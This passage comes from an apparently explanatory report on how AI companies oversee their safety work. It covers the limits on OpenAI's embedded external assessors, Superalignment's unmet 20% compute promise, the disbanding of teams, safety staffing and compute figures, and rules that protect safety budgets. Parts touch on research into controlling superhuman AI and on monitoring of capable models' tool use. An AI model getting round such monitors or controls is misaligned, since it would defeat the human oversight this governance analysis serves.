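1. Transluce takes a disagreement about access, redactions or other conditions to its contact at OpenAI.
2. If they can't settle it, Transluce can take it to OpenAI's executives and the SSC.
3. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also raise the matter with the SSC directly.

The third step lets a safety concern bypass the executives, but the published terms don't name the contact or set deadlines. The pilot lasts six weeks, so a dispute that takes two weeks to settle would use up a third of it.

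OpenAI also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can't overrule a refusal, but it can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so the directors will have information that doesn't pass through the safety head or the research chief.

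Transluce's terms don't necessarily apply to the other three assessors. The place to check the general rules is the section on oversight and dispute resolution in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's agreement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable.

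Employees can't easily use the assessors to raise concerns confidentially. If someone whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Even so, an evaluator who wanted to report missing test questions without her managers finding out would be safer using the Integrity Line.

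Korbak wrote that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get the same access as employees, which Sam Altman had promised in September. In response to such criticism, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Within three weeks, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). It isn't clear whether Apollo had already taken the matter to the SSC. If so, the committee had either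 sided with OpenAI or not yet settled the dispute. Otherwise, Apollo may have expected more from public pressure than from the committee.

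## Who sets the safety team's projects, staff and computing budget

A hotline or an outside assessor can get a warning to the directors only after someone has run the test that reveals the problem, and a safety team without enough staff or computing power may never run that test.

Companies decide a safety team's projects, staff and computing budget on different schedules. A company typically sets goals and headcount once a year and revises them every few months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI reassessed its computing budget every quarter in 2023 and 2024, and that researchers could ask for more in between. An executive can move engineers to an urgent launch in an afternoon. If a ten-person safety team lends two people to a launch for six weeks, four times a year, it loses 48 of its 520 person-weeks, or about 9%, even though nobody has cut its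 budget.

The entries in this table are inferences from what each manager usually controls, and a company can assign the powers differently.

| Decision | Safety head under the chief executive | Under the research chief | Under the product or legal chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals for the year | Chief executive, on the safety head's proposal | Research chief, alongside the training plan | Product or legal chief, alongside launches or legal duties |
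| Hiring | Chief executive, in the company budget | Research chief, from the research headcount | Product or legal chief, from their own headcount |
| Computing time | Chief executive, if the safety head and research chief disagree | Research chief | Often the research chief, at the manager's request |
| Moving people to an urgent launch | Safety head, unless the chief executive overrules her | Research chief | Product or legal chief |

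A safety head who reports to the product or legal chief is probably in the weakest position to get chips, because her manager doesn't control them. Tarnbrook's general counsel could approve three new evaluators in a morning but still have to ask the research chief for the computing time they need.

The safety head's manager also affects where extra chips can come from. Unless the company buys more, they have to come from customers or from capability research, the work of making models more powerful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources in a mathematical model of an AI company. In the model, taking chips from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking them from capability research delays those capabilities. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives, but it also makes customers wait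 longer for better models. A chief executive can choose either source, but a research chief can usually offer only the chips that research already has, and giving them up slows the chief's other work.

### OpenAI's promise to Superalignment

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member.

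Less than a year later, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller amount in the regular quarterly budget. When it asked for extra chips between budgets, executives routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

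The sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. Leike said much the same under his own name when he resigned in May 2024: "Sometimes we were struggling for compute." *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of a 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker, puts the team's share at one to two percent of the company's computing power, often on the oldest hardware.

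OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't answer Kahn's request for comment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to keep "elevating" its safety work. They described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. The parts of their reply that Kahn reports don't mention the 20%.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled by early 2024, one to two percent of the new total would equal two to four percent of the July 2023 amount, far below 20% but only a little below 5%. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for work on the problem and expected many teams to contribute,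 so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. The team had little chance of holding anyone to a promise worded this loosely.

Few safety teams have had a better-placed leader than Sutskever, who had a research chief's title and sat on the board that could dismiss the chief executive. But he apparently didn't control the computing budget. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Altman, and after Altman's return he left the board and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after that, because the team had lost the only person with enough influence to argue for them. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

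Both accounts could be true. If the shortage began early, even a co-founder with a board seat couldn't get the promised chips while he was in favor. If it worsened after November, whatever protection the team had depended on his standing with Altman. There is no sign that the executives needed anyone's approval to give the team less than OpenAI had announced.

About 25 people remained on the team when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. The new Safety and Security Committee then had 90 days to evaluate the company's processes and safeguards, according to *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024). It isn't clear whether that review covered the promised 20% of computing power. Former employee Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in an interview with Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on long-term risks had left by August. The four-year promise runs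 until July 2027, but it isn't clear whether anyone at OpenAI still tracks it.

### Fixed amounts, fixed shares and requests

OpenAI's promise was a fixed amount because it covered only computing power "secured to date". Suppose Tarnbrook has 1,000 units of computing power and promises 200 of them to safety. A year later it has 4,000 units. The safety team's 200 units are now 5% of the total, and the models the team has to study have probably become much larger.

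| Arrangement | Tarnbrook has 1,000 units | Tarnbrook has 4,000 units | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 200 (20%) | 200 (5%) | Whoever made the promise, though growth shrinks the share without any decision |
| Fixed share | 200 (20%) | 800 (20%) | Whoever can change the percentage, or the definition of safety work |
| Case-by-case requests | Whatever the executive approves | Whatever the executive approves | The executive, by refusing the next request |

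Growth this fast is realistic. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. If Tarnbrook's computing budget quadrupled again, to 16,000 units, the safety team's 200 units would be 1.25% of it.

A fixed amount gives the safety team more than a fixed share if the company shrinks enough. If Tarnbrook's total fell to 500 units, a fixed 200 units would be 40% of it, while a 20% share would be only 100. Promising the larger of the two would protect the team whether the company grew or shrank, although a struggling company would find that promise hard to keep.

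Requests suit a new project whose needs nobody can predict. But each request makes safety compete with everything else, and an executive can refuse it without breaking a promise. *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, cites people quoted by the Financial Times who said that by early 2026 OpenAI researchers increasingly had to compete for computing credits and executive approval. Mark Chen replied that foundational research still received most of the company's computing power. That may be true, but most foundational research at an AI company is not safety research, so his reply is weak evidence of how much safety received.

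### How the Mission Alignment team ended

A safety team can also lose its projects while everyone keeps their job. OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. In early 2026 the company disbanded the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere in the company, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

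OpenAI described the change as a routine reorganization at a fast-moving company. A spokesperson quoted in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* said the former members were doing similar work in their new roles but couldn't say where they had gone. Data Phoenix reported that Achiam would work with the physicist Jason Pruet, and that it was unclear whether Achiam would lead a team. Achiam later left OpenAI.

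A research agenda can end even if its researchers go on doing "similar work". If each of the seven spent one day a week on the old projects, together they would do the work of 1.4 full-time people, but nobody would decide which project came first or request chips for all of them. Each person would also have a new manager with other goals, who might not count the old projects in the next performance review. All the old projects could stop within a year without anyone deciding to end them.

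Requiring the board's consent to close a safety team might have prevented the closure of Mission Alignment, if it counted as a safety team. Its task was broader than testing models or making them safe, so closing it may have had little effect on safety tests.

There is a reasonable case for spreading safety staff across a company. Constantin argues that in a central team, warnings may get filed without anyone acting on them. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that Google and Meta have also scattered their safety and responsibility staff, arguing, like OpenAI, that the work should happen throughout the company. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. Staff spread across a company may be able to promote its mission well, but they would find it harder to run a two-year experiment that needs a shared budget.

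Someone inside OpenAI could test the company's explanation by listing the team's projects from January 2026 and checking which still had an owner, a plan and computing time in July. The reorganization of the safety teams that month makes the comparison harder because it gave some staff another new manager.

Moving the leader to a new job can have a similar effect even if the team survives. Aleksander Mądry, who founded OpenAI's preparedness team, moved to another research role in 2024, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Dylan Scandinaro led the team for only about five months before moving to the narrower subject of AI that improves itself, according to Constantin. Each new leader can drop the previous leader's projects, so research that takes two years may not be finished if the leader changes twice in that time.

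### Figures on staff and spending

The columnist Parmy Olson published the best recent estimate of safety staff, which she called rough, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* in March 2026. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarizes her column, puts the total at about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

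It isn't clear what counted as safety work. If OpenAI's 200 include people who build filters for ChatGPT, and another company's count covers only researchers, the two numbers aren't comparable. A count of full-time staff also misses engineers who spend one day a week on safety. Spreading a seven-person team across other departments could lower the count by seven, even if those people do as much safety work as before.

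Headcount doesn't show what the staff have to work with, either. Superalignment had about 25 people and still couldn't run some of its experiments.

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers only one week and excludes the chips that serve customers. If serving customers took half of Anthropic's chips and research and development took the other half, safety work would use about 3% of the total.

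Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to You's estimate. If all of it had gone to research, and the July week was typical, safety's share would have been about $600 million. That is a rough upper limit, and the real amount was probably much lower because serving customers is expensive.

Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work, but outsiders may soon be able to check. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like this one.

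In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it monitors. The figure resembles the old promise but measures something different. OpenAI didn't say how much of its computing power is monitored, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If monitored activity used a tenth of OpenAI's chips, the monitoring would take another 2%. None of that would necessarily go to the kind of research Superalignment did.

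### Ways to protect a budget

In September, Tarnbrook's research chief moved a third of the safety team's chips to a late training run. A company can write several kinds of rules to guard against such a move.

A written commitment to reserve a share of computing power for safety has to specify the total it applies to, what counts as safety work, and how often someone measures the share. OpenAI's promise lacked clear rules on the last two. Such a commitment should also account for the kind of chip, because a company could otherwise meet its target with its oldest hardware.

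*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could keep such records. The company would log each computing job's chip-hours, chip type, user and model, then classify the jobs and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen designed the method to verify a slowdown in AI development, so it separates capability research from everything else and would need another category to track a safety budget. They think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of the total, the error could be as large as a company's whole safety budget.

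Safety's share of computing power can also rise as models improve. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a forum post, proposes that companies give safety 25% of their computing power by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale of overall ability, and more after that. The post gives 169 as the score of a leading model in the fall of 2026. It bases the 25% loosely on the share of a nuclear plant's construction costs that goes to safety, which is weak support for the exact number. The idea of tying the increase to a score is more useful, because a company can agree to it before it has to give anything up. But the company may also try to rewrite the promise when it has to hand over the computing power, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

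**Requiring board consent to cuts** would have stopped the September move only if the rule covered temporary transfers. The rule also needs to cover a fall in the safety team's share of computing. Otherwise Tarnbrook could grow from 1,000 units to 4,000 and leave its safety team with 200 without asking the directors. Since directors meet rarely, the rule could let the chief executive approve transfers of up to two weeks and require board consent for longer ones.

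**Published goals** let outsiders compare what a company planned with what it did. OpenAI published a goal for Superalignment and the percentage of computing power the team would get, and the team still got less than promised. But the percentage gave former staff and reporters a number to cite, and Kahn's story would have been much weaker without it. A goal such as "test every new model for hidden abilities before employees use it" is easier to check than a goal to solve a research problem in four years. Companies may respond by publishing only the goals they are sure to meet.

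**A named officer responsible for resources** gives the safety team someone to complain to and the directors someone to question. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has this duty, and the European code lists computing power among the resources a company must provide. The officer needs either control over some chips or the right to report a shortage to the board. If Tarnbrook gave the job to its research chief, he would have to report on his own transfer.

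OpenAI's monitoring suggests that a company can also tie safety spending to the amount of research it runs. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. A research leader who wants to run more of this work therefore has to pay for more monitoring, and the safety budget grows without a new request. This method funds safeguards attached to a particular run, but not open-ended research. Priority access to computing can also help a safety team when chips are short. When OpenAI built more secure systems after the Hugging Face break-in, it moved safety and alignment work into them first.

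Most companies would probably do best to put the safety team's minimum share of the computing budget in writing, have someone outside research measure the team's actual share every quarter, and require the directors' consent to go below the minimum.

### When a fixed budget wastes chips

A fixed budget may not match a safety team's needs as they change. Suppose Tarnbrook's safety team is entitled to 800 units but has experiments ready for only 500. The other 300 sit idle while a training run waits, or the team invents weak experiments to avoid losing them next year. Superalignment might have had this problem if OpenAI had kept its promise. The refused requests show that the team's 25 people wanted more chips than they got, but not that they could have used a fifth of the company's computing power.

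A safety team with a ring-fenced computing budget can lend out chips it isn't using, so they don't have to sit idle. At Tarnbrook, the Vice President could lend the 300 units to the research chief until a fixed date and recall them earlier for an urgent test. The research chief would have to ask for the units, but he would get nearly the same use out of them as if he had taken them. The company could also guarantee the safety team a smaller share, such as 15%, and let it request another 5%.

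Gan offers some support for committing early. In his model, a company loses little by promising safety a constant share before it knows how well safety research will work, unless the safety work also makes models more capable. That exception may matter a lot, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. The result also depends on the values Gan assumed, so a particular company can't use it to work out how much it would waste.

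Records of the loans would help the directors set the next year's share. If the safety team lends out a third of its chips every quarter, the directors have a good reason to lower the team's share or to hire more safety researchers. If the team keeps recalling chips early, its share is probably too small.
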